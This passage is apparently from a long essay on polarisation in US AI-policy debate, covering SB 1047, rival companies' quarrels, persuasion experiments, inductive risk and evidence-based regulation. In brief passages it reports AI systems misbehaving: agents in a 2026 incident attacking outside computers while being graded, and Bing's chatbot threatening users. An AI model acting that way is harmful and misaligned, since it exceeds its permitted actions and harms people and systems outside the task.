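| Developers would have to prove that no use of a model could cause catastrophe (several opponents) | "Reasonable assurance", defined as less than certainty | Reasonable care |
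| The shutdown rule would kill open-source AI (the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li) | Unclear about models already released for download | Only models the developer controls |
| Small start-ups would have to comply (several opponents) | Only above $100 million of training, or a very large amount of fine-tuning | The same, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |
| The state could sue only after a catastrophe (Wiener) | It could sue over negligent safety practices before any harm | It could sue once harm had happened or was imminent |

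Y Combinator falsely claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to predict what a criminal would do with their software. A more accurate version was available from its own side. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, a16z, said on its website that developers could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency, which is very different from failing to predict misuse.

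The firm's reply to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), also contains a better objection to the perjury clause. Company officers would have had to swear to the size of risks nobody knew how to measure, and their lawyers would have told them to list every conceivable danger, which would have made the statements less useful to the state. The firm's argument that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost was weaker. The clause it quoted set a threshold in computing operations rather than dollars, but it was so high that the firm could name only three existing models above it.

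Brookings did not check supporters' claims, so it did not mention Wiener's mistake. He wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". By Brookings' own account, the bill then allowed the attorney general to sue over negligent practices before any harm occurred. Legislators removed that power in August at Anthropic's request, so Wiener's description was closer to the later bill than to the one he was defending.

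It is harder to show that these mistakes changed the outcome. Newsom (2024), the California governor's message vetoing the bill, does not repeat the claims about jail or start-ups. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller and more specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. That is almost the opposite of a complaint about the burden on small companies. Brookings suggests, more plausibly, that misdescription weakened the bill before it reached him, because the claim about proving safety helped persuade legislators to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", probably a less demanding standard. But courts have applied reasonable care for centuries, so legislators also had a good legal reason for the change.

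The episode also does not establish that polarisation caused the false claims. Companies have long exaggerated the effects of bills they dislike, and the investors who opposed this one had money at stake. Polarisation may have made people more ready to believe the worst about the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes a campaign website that offered voters a form letter to send to their representatives, and probably few of those voters had read the bill.

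### Arguing about motives

Supporters of SB 1047 sometimes dismissed objections by pointing to who made them. Gandhi (2024) did so at least in the headline, *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation*. But some of the same objections came from people outside the large technology companies. A letter from the House Science Committee Democrats raised one that needs an answer whoever makes it, arguing that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for what other people did with them.

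A year later Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a speech that became the subject of a larger quarrel. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 431*, compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the frightening shapes are real creatures. He supported the comparison with some claims that people could check, saying that Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of awareness of its own situation and that AI had begun writing useful parts of the software for its successors. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and AI systems that misbehave.

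David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the accusation but judges Clark and Amodei sincere. Sincerity does not rule out capture, because someone can honestly favour rules that also help their company. But accusing Clark of capture does not answer his claims about AI. His claim about software has held up well. By September 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing over 90 per cent of the company's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

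A company's motives matter much more when outsiders have to take its word for something, such as the results of unpublished tests, than when everyone can see the evidence. Anyone who suspects, as Sacks does, that Anthropic exaggerates the dangers therefore has a reason to support Clark's proposal, since compulsory disclosure would give critics more to check.

Clark also questioned his opponents' motives. He said some people were "spending tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI was just a tool. He did not name them or answer their arguments, and he said anyone who believed the creature wasn't real was guaranteed to lose.

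### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies fell out over whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand over some of its decisions. They reasoned that it would be irrational to refuse to let AI decide once it was demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases. Mills relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the company's discussions, but also quoted Amodei, who had argued in February that people would do better to let AI decide where lives or safety were at stake. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

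Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had already written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

Amodei responded on the day of the report, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei said he opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

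The report and Amodei's denial are mostly consistent. He rejected the headline's idea of surrendering free will, but did not wholly reject handing over some decisions, which was the subject of the article. His distinction is useful but doesn't cover the hardest cases. An AI system that chose which patients received scarce organs, for example, would be completing a task but also exercising a power over people that normally belongs to public institutions.

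The argument also mixed predictions with recommendations. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the idea of a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that they did not always think a handover would be good. Someone who predicts that people will lose control of their decisions may be warning against it.

Amodei then questioned his rivals' motives. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him accusing them of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. People could at least check the claim about products by comparing what each company lets its AI do without approval.

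This quarrel is poor evidence about the two regulatory camps, because Amodei and Altman had both called for slower AI development that autumn. Much of the quarrel came from commercial rivalry. Anthropic had begun selling shares to the public the week before, and its competitors had an interest in making it look strange to investors and customers.

### Whether accusations of bias stop people being persuaded

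*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports the closest experiment on this kind of accusation. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed the belief with ChatGPT for three rounds, while the chatbot tried to change their mind without saying anything false.

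Before the conversation, one group read nothing, a second read a general warning that AI can be biased, and a third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The fourth read the third group's warning, along with details of Altman's political donations and remarks and a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed, either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

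| What people read first | Fall in agreement with the belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| ChatGPT favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's donations, remarks and photograph | 0.86 | 28% |

The general warning made no significant difference, so the harm seems to have come from mentioning the other party. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34 per cent among those who read no warning and 22 per cent among those who read the strongest one.

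People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, rather than ignoring it. Their conversations might even have scored higher on a measure that gives credit for reasons, although fewer of these people changed their minds.

The experiment is only an analogy for the debate over AI regulation, because none of the conversations concerned AI policy and the speaker was a chatbot rather than a scientist or an official. Economists largely agree about the beliefs discussed in the experiment, so participants who resisted persuasion usually stayed wrong. Experts have no such agreement about the risk of extinction from AI, and someone who discounts a laboratory's warnings about it may be right to do so. The experiment does make it plausible that calling AI safety a Democratic cause would make the evidence for it less persuasive to Republicans, but nobody has measured by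 how much.

### What the argument leaves out

A debate can also go wrong when everyone pays attention to the same few conflicts. *Turning a Blind Eye* (Foundation for American Innovation, October 2025) argued that each camp in AI policy attends only to the other's projects. People worried about safety obsessed over the coming super PACs, while accelerationists fretted about SB 53, which the commentary describes as mostly good. It argues that defenders of the status quo, who usually have the most influence over politics, carried on unnoticed.

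The commentary contains no data and does not identify an important decision that both camps missed. State records give it some support, since most AI laws states passed from 2023 to 2025 did not regulate AI companies and so fell outside the main dispute. But some of those laws may have received little attention because they were minor. A better test would compare the bills each camp's newsletters covered in a year with the bills that passed and what those bills did.

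Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who doubts that superintelligence is coming, also thinks the debate is too narrow, but for nearly the opposite reason (*The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, 2025). He writes that people at AI policy meetings work hard to avoid seeming partisan, agreeing on inoffensive words such as "safety" and "responsibility" and treating questions about corporate power as too political to raise. He regrets the loss of the kind of argument people once had about the Chevrolet Corvair, whose unsafe design led manufacturers to change how they built cars.

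His evidence is his own experience of conferences, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But it does show how avoiding conflict can narrow a discussion. If people at a meeting can agree only on proposals that offend nobody, they may never consider making companies legally responsible for a bad design.

### Whether people bend their beliefs about AI to fit their policies

Experiments on climate change found that people who dislike a proposed rule are motivated to believe that the danger it addresses is small, an effect called solution aversion. Opponents of AI regulation might likewise play down AI's risks, and people who dislike AI might insist that it does not work.

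An article in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues against licences for AI developers and limits on computing power, partly on the grounds that AI progress is slowing. It supports this by arguing that research fields tend to make their easiest discoveries first. But it also says that a forecast by people who fear AI reads like "confessions from a psychiatric ward", which does not answer the forecast. The prediction of a slowdown has held up poorly. By November 2026, Mills reported, breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced people inside the industry that superintelligence was imminent.

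Salvaggio was equally dismissive from the other direction, calling AI "hopelessly stupid" and attributing many of its apparent improvements to tricks of presentation. That view has proved no more accurate. But he wants more attention to the harm AI does now, so avoiding regulation is not his reason for doubting its abilities.

These examples cannot show which belief came first. The City Journal article may oppose strict rules because its author expects slow progress, rather than the other way round. People with high expectations of AI can also disagree about regulation. Andreessen expects AI to save many lives and opposes regulation, while Clark expects it to become extremely powerful and wants companies to disclose more.

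No well-known survey has tested people's knowledge of what current AI can do and compared it with the rules they support. The nearest evidence comes from the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters worried less than experts about an AI catastrophe and underestimated AI progress by more. But the tournament took place before the camps formed and did not compare supporters of regulation with opponents. Enthusiasm for AI also does not reliably lead people to oppose rules, since many of the most optimistic people in the Annenberg survey thought the government had regulated too little.

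Commercial interests could distort claims about AI as easily as political interests could. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave the public conflicting accounts of how AI would affect office jobs. Axios complained in *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) that the conflict made it nearly impossible to know what to expect.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show all participants the same test results on whether a model helps novices make a dangerous virus. They would tell half that bad results would lead to strict licensing, and the other half that developers would fix the problem voluntarily. If opponents of regulation found the evidence less convincing when told it would lead to licensing, their opposition to the policy would be influencing how they judged the evidence.

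### The case for open conflict

A quieter debate would not necessarily be better, because conflict gives people a reason to pay attention to a technical subject. Even while vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about AI's threats. Clark argued in his speech that public debate makes much bigger policy changes possible than private discussion among experts does.

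Conflict can also expose weak arguments and bad drafting. Brookings acknowledges that an early version of SB 1047 left the original developer responsible for a model no matter how much others altered it. Legislators fixed that, and later clarified the shutdown rule that had worried supporters of open-source AI. Soon after the veto, Kohler and Klaus (2024) argued in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that supporters of regulation could learn from the fight and tailor their next attempt. Wiener's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, required developers to publish safety plans but left out SB 1047's ban on releasing risky models.

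The letters between Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz meet several of the tests of good discussion, even though the two sides were bitter opponents. Each quoted the other's claims and answered them in turn. For example, Wiener argued that developers could not escape the law by leaving California, because it covered anyone who did business there. The firm replied that the text contained no such condition. A lawyer could settle that point by reading the bill, unlike an argument about who is fear-mongering.

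The third argument for conflict is that it gives voters a choice. In 1950 a committee of the American Political Science Association complained that the two parties were too alike for voters to hold either responsible for what government did. But years of conflict over AI have not given many people a choice they want. About half of American adults agreed with neither party's AI policy in July 2026. In the New York primary where the super PACs spent the most, both leading candidates promised to regulate AI.

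These benefits come from disagreement, and people can disagree without forming hostile parties. The legislators who fixed flaws in SB 1047 needed critics who had read the bill, but those critics could belong to either party. In the 2013 experiment on party cues, people who knew that the parties disagreed but thought them fairly close still tended to side with the stronger argument.

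## The proposal to separate claims about capabilities from questions of governance

The fight over SB 1047 mixed the question of whether AI models would soon be able to help someone cause mass casualties with the question of whether California should regulate the companies that build them. Some people who want a better debate propose taking such questions one at a time. Both camps would first try to settle what AI can do now and forecast what it will do later, using evidence they both accept. They would then argue openly about what each rule would achieve and which values would justify its drawbacks.

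Suppose a legislature is considering compulsory tests of AI models for biological risks. Under this proposal, supporters and opponents would agree in advance on a trial of how much a model helps novices, and on what result would count as dangerous. An opponent who cared most about delays to new medicines would then have to say so instead of attacking the trial. The findings could still change people's views of the law, but people should not accept or reject findings based on whether they support it.

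### The case for starting with facts

*What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, an essay announcing a series of discussions called AI Soup, argues that disputes over AI policy often look like clashes of values but start from unstated assumptions about facts. In 2023, for example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 15 per cent chance that by 2030 an AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures all the energy of a star. The same year, the economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half of a percentage point to annual American growth. People with such different expectations will find each other's policies baffling even if they want the same things.

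The essay proposes five questions for people to discuss first, but only two are mainly about AI's abilities: how soon AI will transform the world, and whether a catastrophe could come without warning. Whether countries could cooperate to control AI is a question about governments. Whether the world would be safer with one dominant power or several is partly a question about how much concentrated power people will tolerate. The last question is whether AI systems should have rights, which facts may never settle, according to the essay.

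It also says that opponents of regulation generally seem to think AI won't be that big a deal. Some do, but Andreessen opposes regulation because he expects AI to save many lives, so better evidence of what AI can do might make him more opposed. In 2023, Sætra and Danaher advised judging particular risks separately from the politics of risk, and their advice did not depend on any theory of why people oppose rules.

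### Three claims under one name

Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "normal technology" shows how opinions about AI's future become linked to opinions about regulation, because it combines a description, a prediction and a prescription. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can control and predict that its large economic and social effects will take decades. They prescribe resilience, meaning preparing society to absorb shocks, and reject "nonproliferation", meaning limiting who can obtain powerful AI.

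A reader could accept any of these without the others. Someone who expects AI to take decades to transform the economy might still want strict rules now, because biased hiring software already does harm. Another person who expects superintelligence within two years might oppose licences because they would leave a few companies in control of it.

Many readers have treated the three as one. A reviewer on the legal scholarship site Jotwell took the essay to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature. This fairly summarises its view of licences, but Narayanan and Kapoor also favour transparency requirements, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, all of which may need new laws. Interest in the essay also surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called this strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal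 technology*. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if its abilities improve rapidly, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is a reason to change one's mind about their view.

Critics of the essay combine the same questions. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens moves directly from how different AI may be to how urgently people must govern it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, concentrates on the forecast. It argues that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan and Kapoor expect steady progress over a few decades towards systems that can replace people in much of what they do.

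Hostility to AI companies may have discouraged people on the left from taking an interest in what the companies' products can do. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right. If so, many of the people who most want to restrain these companies have left it to others to work out what the companies are building.

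Narayanan and Kapoor's three claims cannot be completely separated, though, because their prediction partly assumes good governance. They expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, and existing safety regulation to help enforce this. If companies hurried or governments repealed those regulations, the prediction could fail. The guide calls their view "as much a prescription as a prediction".

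They also argue that AI's risks arise from deployment rather than development. That is a factual claim, and the incident that alarmed Amodei in 2026 counts against it. The agents attacked outside computers while a program was grading their work, which suggests that some dangers arise before release.

### High expectations without the usual conclusions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues take a position that is hard to place in either camp. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they do not conclude that society should slow it down. They also do not expect a superintelligence to remove every obstacle if developers are left alone. They expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They want to reform institutions and build many kinds of defence against AI's risks,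 of which making models behave well would be only one.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that drugs must still go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics are right about the trials but should also ask whether drug testing could become faster, for example through computer simulation. Two people could agree on how good AI is at finding drugs and still disagree about how much faster testing could become.

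This shows that the proposal needs to separate at least two factual questions, what AI can do and how fast its use will change society. Kapoor and colleagues are still not neutral. They write that resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI stand in the way of progress, which is a judgement about how much to value speed compared with protecting established professions and safeguards.

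They also report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research. This finding is compatible with Amodei's claim that AI is already speeding up its own development, since AI could save researchers a great deal of time on programming and experiments without being able to run a good research project alone. Whether the law should impose the waiting period that Amodei wants before a new model helps to build its successor also depends on what evaluators could discover in that time and what would be lost by waiting.

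### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what the separation can and cannot achieve. Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe without a proposed rule, r the share of that chance the rule would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happened, and C the cost of the rule, in the same units as L. For someone who goes by average outcomes, the rule is worth having if

p × r × L > C.

Suppose L is 1,000. Ann thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely but expects the rule to do almost nothing, perhaps because she thinks the danger will come from foreign developers. Bill thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but expects the rule to work quite well.

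| | p | r | Expected benefit (p × r × L) | If the rule costs 1.5 | If the rule costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 1% | 1.0 | Opposes | Supports |
| Bill | 1% | 20% | 2.0 | Supports | Supports |

Ann is ten times as worried as Bill, but if the rule has a cost of 1.5, she opposes it and he supports it. Anyone who guessed how worried they were from their positions on the rule would be wrong about both.

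Suppose research settles the chance of catastrophe. If Bill comes to accept Ann's 10 per cent, his expected benefit rises to 20 and he still supports the rule, while she still opposes it. If Ann instead comes to accept Bill's 1 per cent, her expected benefit falls to 0.1 and they still disagree. Agreement about how well the rule works would end the dispute. If both thought it would remove 20 per cent of the risk, both would support it, and if both thought it would remove 1 per cent, both would oppose it.

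If Ann and Bill instead both expected the rule to remove a tenth of the risk, her benefit would be 10 and his would be 1.0, so they would disagree only because of p, the chance of catastrophe. Writing the argument out in parts lets people see which part to investigate. They can also see that "governance" includes its own factual question, how well a rule works, which better tests of AI models may not help answer.

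Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of reasoning is "unviable" as a way to make policy. They point out in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game, but nobody has either kind of basis for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. It may even be unclear whether a policy would raise or lower that chance, since limiting access to AI might make a catastrophe more likely. They add that the formula has no obvious place for the wrong a state does when it restricts people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

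These are good reasons not to use the formula to choose a law. Estimates as far apart as those of the forecasters in the 2023 collaboration would give very different expected benefits for the same rule. But Ann and Bill can still use the formula to find where they disagree, even if their numbers are rough. And a legislator who refuses to estimate any probability still has to decide whether a danger is likely enough to justify a rule's cost.

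Narayanan and Kapoor would instead look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is right. Their list includes early-warning systems, legal protection for outside researchers and more technical expertise in government. This resembles lowering the rule's cost to 0.5, where Ann and Bill both support it. Their approach works less well for the policies that divide the camps most. They explain that restricting powerful models might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power if AI turned out to be a normal technology, while releasing models openly would have the opposite benefits and risks. To judge those policies, people need some view of which future is more likely.

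### Whether the two questions can be kept apart

Under the proposal, views about AI can still inform views on regulation. Someone who learns from a test that a model can guide a novice through building a biological weapon has a good reason to want stricter rules. The proposal only rules out letting views on regulation influence beliefs about what AI can do. An investor's dislike of licences and a campaigner's support for them are equally irrelevant to whether the test result is correct.

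A harder problem for the proposal is that rules change what AI can do, because a developer's safeguards may depend on the law. Forecasts of danger, including some from the 2023 collaboration, can therefore already contain a guess about regulation.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving two estimates instead of one. For example, a researcher could ask them how likely an AI-assisted attack would be by 2030 if Congress passed a particular testing law, and how likely it would be otherwise. The difference between the answers is an estimate of the law's effect. Researchers can also test the same model with its safeguards on and off. People would still disagree, but a critic could see whether an estimate was low because the forecaster thought AI was harmless or because they expected strict rules.

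### What to measure and how much proof to demand

Philosophers raise the deeper objection that nobody can settle the facts without making value judgements. In 1953 Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

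In a hypothetical trial, 12 of 100 novices succeed at a harmless substitute for a dangerous task with a model's help, and 8 of 100 succeed without it. If the model made no difference and a tenth of all novices could do the task, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 40 per cent of the time. By the usual scientific standard, the trial has not shown that the model helps, but it has not shown that the model is safe either. Someone thinking about a pandemic might be alarmed by a possible 50 per cent increase in successful attackers. The two camps could therefore agree on the results and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

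Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. The proposal relies on roughly the same division of labour, but this does not remove the difficulty. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the evidence is good enough to support that figure.

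Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that judgements of this kind begin even earlier. One of her examples was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times over 12 years and counted different numbers of cancers, because some growths were borderline. Someone who most fears missing a danger will tend to call a borderline growth cancer, while someone who most fears needless regulation will tend not to. Evaluators face similar choices when a model gives an attacker advice that is partly right.

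Douglas argued that values can properly affect how much evidence we demand, but must not take the place of evidence. Someone who fears a pandemic may ask for stronger proof that a model is safe, but must not treat their wish for a law as a sign that the model is dangerous. Her distinction keeps the most important part of the proposal, though it means giving up the idea that experts could settle the facts without making any value judgements.

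Choosing what to test is also difficult. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what it tested and whether the two match. They apply this to GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which experts with doctorates score about 65 per cent. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer such questions, but weak evidence that it can reason like a scientist in general. A claim can still be true when the test offered for it is too narrow, and AI's 2026 breakthroughs in mathematics are far better evidence of reasoning than GPQA scores. As Salaudeen and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark results to classify AI by risk, so a poorly chosen test can misdirect regulation.

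People disagree even about what it would mean for AI to outperform humans. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The writer Scott Alexander replied that there was no reason for evolution to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that he missed their point, because they count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability. A model could therefore clearly beat forecasters who have no software without settling the disagreement.

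Bender's (2026) more basic complaint, in *Artificial Intelligence*, is that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. This is a good objection to claims like "AI can do science", but a weaker one to the claim that a particular model, with a stated set of tools, can find a certain kind of software flaw more often than a professional can. Other critics object to forecasts altogether. The philosopher Lazar, in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, reports their complaint that discussing what AI may do in future lends credence to marketing hype, and notes that people said the same about the ethics of nanotechnology in the 2000s. But keeping a public record of which forecasts came true would discourage hype more than refusing to discuss future AI, which would leave most of the predicting to the companies that sell it.

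Both camps can avoid most of these problems by choosing the task, the comparison and the threshold before anyone sees the results. If they cannot agree on a threshold, evaluators can publish the counts and say what each side's threshold would imply. In the imaginary trial, one side would conclude that the model was dangerous and the other would ask for a larger trial, and a legislator could see that they disagreed about how much proof to require.

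### When the same evidence supports both sides

*Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (Takahashi, 2026) uses AI regulation to illustrate a theory of why people with the same evidence disagree. According to the theory, people differ in which kinds of evidence they rely on, how many possibilities they keep open, how readily they change their minds and how far ahead they look. These habits also affect what they read, so their views of the world diverge over time. One person comes to expect early use of a technology to bring mistakes and then improvements, while another expects a lack of regulation to bring accidents and then a loss of trust.

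Both could cite the 2026 attack by AI agents as support. It did little damage, which fits the first person's view that developers learn from minor failures. It also fits the second person's view that unregulated developers are having accidents, and that this was an early one.

Takahashi suggests looking for an observation on which the two predictions differ by more than some chosen amount. One example is whether such incidents will become rarer over the next two years. Suppose the first person puts the chance at 80 per cent and the second at 30 per cent. An onlooker who began by thinking each equally likely to be right should give the first person a 73 per cent chance of being right if incidents become rarer (80 divided by the sum of 80 and 30), and a 22 per cent chance if they do not.

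The theory is presented without data, and its descriptions of cautious and enthusiastic people are deliberately simplified. Good tests are also hard to find, as the forecasters in the 2023 collaboration discovered.

Some disagreements will therefore remain when decisions have to be made, whatever evidence is available by then. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* goes further, arguing that most AI debates are not really about evidence, because nobody has seen superintelligence or a fully automated economy. It treats the dispute over early regulation as one about how to act under deep uncertainty. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton want governments to be ready to license frontier development and to order pauses. Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI plan, and Tyler Cowen agree that AI carries real risks, but they prefer to respond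 to specific harms as they appear, through lawsuits, technical standards and disclosure, because regulations are hard to undo.

Some of the facts may be easier to establish than this suggests. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Measurement cannot settle the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade, which depends on events that have not happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor draw this contrast in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and they group the danger that AI will catastrophically pursue the wrong goals with the asteroid, since research may show whether the danger is real. That is hard to reconcile with their prediction that evidence is unlikely to resolve the camps' differences. If they are right to group the two, research could settle one of the largest disagreements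 in the debate, though perhaps not before Congress has to vote.

### Whether asking for evidence first delays it

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that putting facts first can also become an excuse for doing nothing. It criticises a varied group of people who want AI policy to wait for better evidence. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understood AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments make major policy commitments.

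Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of a new kind of disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. If companies hold the evidence and only a law would make them release it, a legislature that waits for that evidence before passing the law may wait indefinitely.

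They therefore distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on releasing certain models, from rules about how developers work, such as a duty to report accidents. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone the first kind but is a reason to adopt the second. They list 15 rules and institutions that would produce evidence, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute.

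The formula from Ann and Bill's dispute shows why someone might reject a strict rule but support a test. Suppose the strict rule would halve the chance of catastrophe at a cost of 6, and the loss from a catastrophe is still 1,000. A legislator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI is harmless and a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. Her overall chance of catastrophe is therefore 1 per cent, and the strict rule's expected benefit is 1% × 50% × 1,000 = 5. She opposes the rule because that is less than its cost.

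Now suppose that compulsory testing would cost 0.2 and reveal whether AI is dangerous. If AI is dangerous, the strict rule would bring a benefit of 10% × 50% × 1,000 = 50, or 44 after its cost. She has a 10 per cent chance of learning this, so testing is worth 4.4 to her on average, many times its cost. This assumes that the tests are reliable, the results come in time and she would act on them; if no result would change her vote, testing is worth nothing to her.

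Casper and colleagues are less convincing about the burdens their proposals would impose. They call the downside of registering large models "practically negligible", which may be true of a form but not of an independent risk assessment. Compulsory documents can also give the government little useful information. Casper and colleagues worry that lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, while Andreessen's firm feared that SB 1047 would produce lists of every conceivable danger.

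Their comparison with tobacco has limits too. They place a cancer doctor's 1965 statement to Congress, which urged no action without "reasonably positive evidence", beside recent statements about AI and ask readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is a good reason for suspicion, and so is their discovery that five of Bommasani's group of 17 had company ties the article did not disclose. But someone who honestly thinks the evidence is weak would say much the same thing. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, while experts still disagree widely about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

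The two sides of this dispute are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues criticise for opposing action on speculative estimates of risk, also want "evidence-seeking policies". A year after asking for evidence in his veto message, Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to disclose information. But few Republicans in California's Assembly voted for it, so even disclosure rules can divide legislators when they are mandatory.

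Legislators could make evidence more useful by agreeing beforehand what they will do with it. A law might require developers to test each frontier model for biological risks, and apply stricter security rules to any model that raises novices' success rate above a stated level. A legislator who expects no model to reach that level could vote for the law because the stricter rules would probably never apply, while one who expects a model to reach it next year could vote for it because they soon would. They would still have to negotiate the level, and a sceptic might fear that a later legislature would lower it, but they would not first have to agree about the future of AI.

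## Attempts to agree on the facts first

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit disagreed about how to regulate AI but backed a shared review of the science. That review became the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, and its latest edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed. About 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated a panel to comment on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers had the final say. Their job was to summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, without recommending any policy.

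Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the disagreement rather than choosing a side. For example, it says some researchers find it implausible that people will lose control of AI, while others think it likely. The report is more definite about biological weapons. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such weapons. Supporters of regulation can use this finding to argue that the law should require such safeguards, while opponents can argue that companies added them without a law.

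Britain, China and the European Union were among the backers of the 2026 edition. The United States, which had backed the previous edition, declined to back this one, although American officials had commented on earlier drafts. So leaving out policy recommendations was not enough to keep the support of the government that matters most to frontier AI. But the United States may not have been objecting to the science. In the same month it voted against the membership of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI, and it was withdrawing from dozens of other international bodies.

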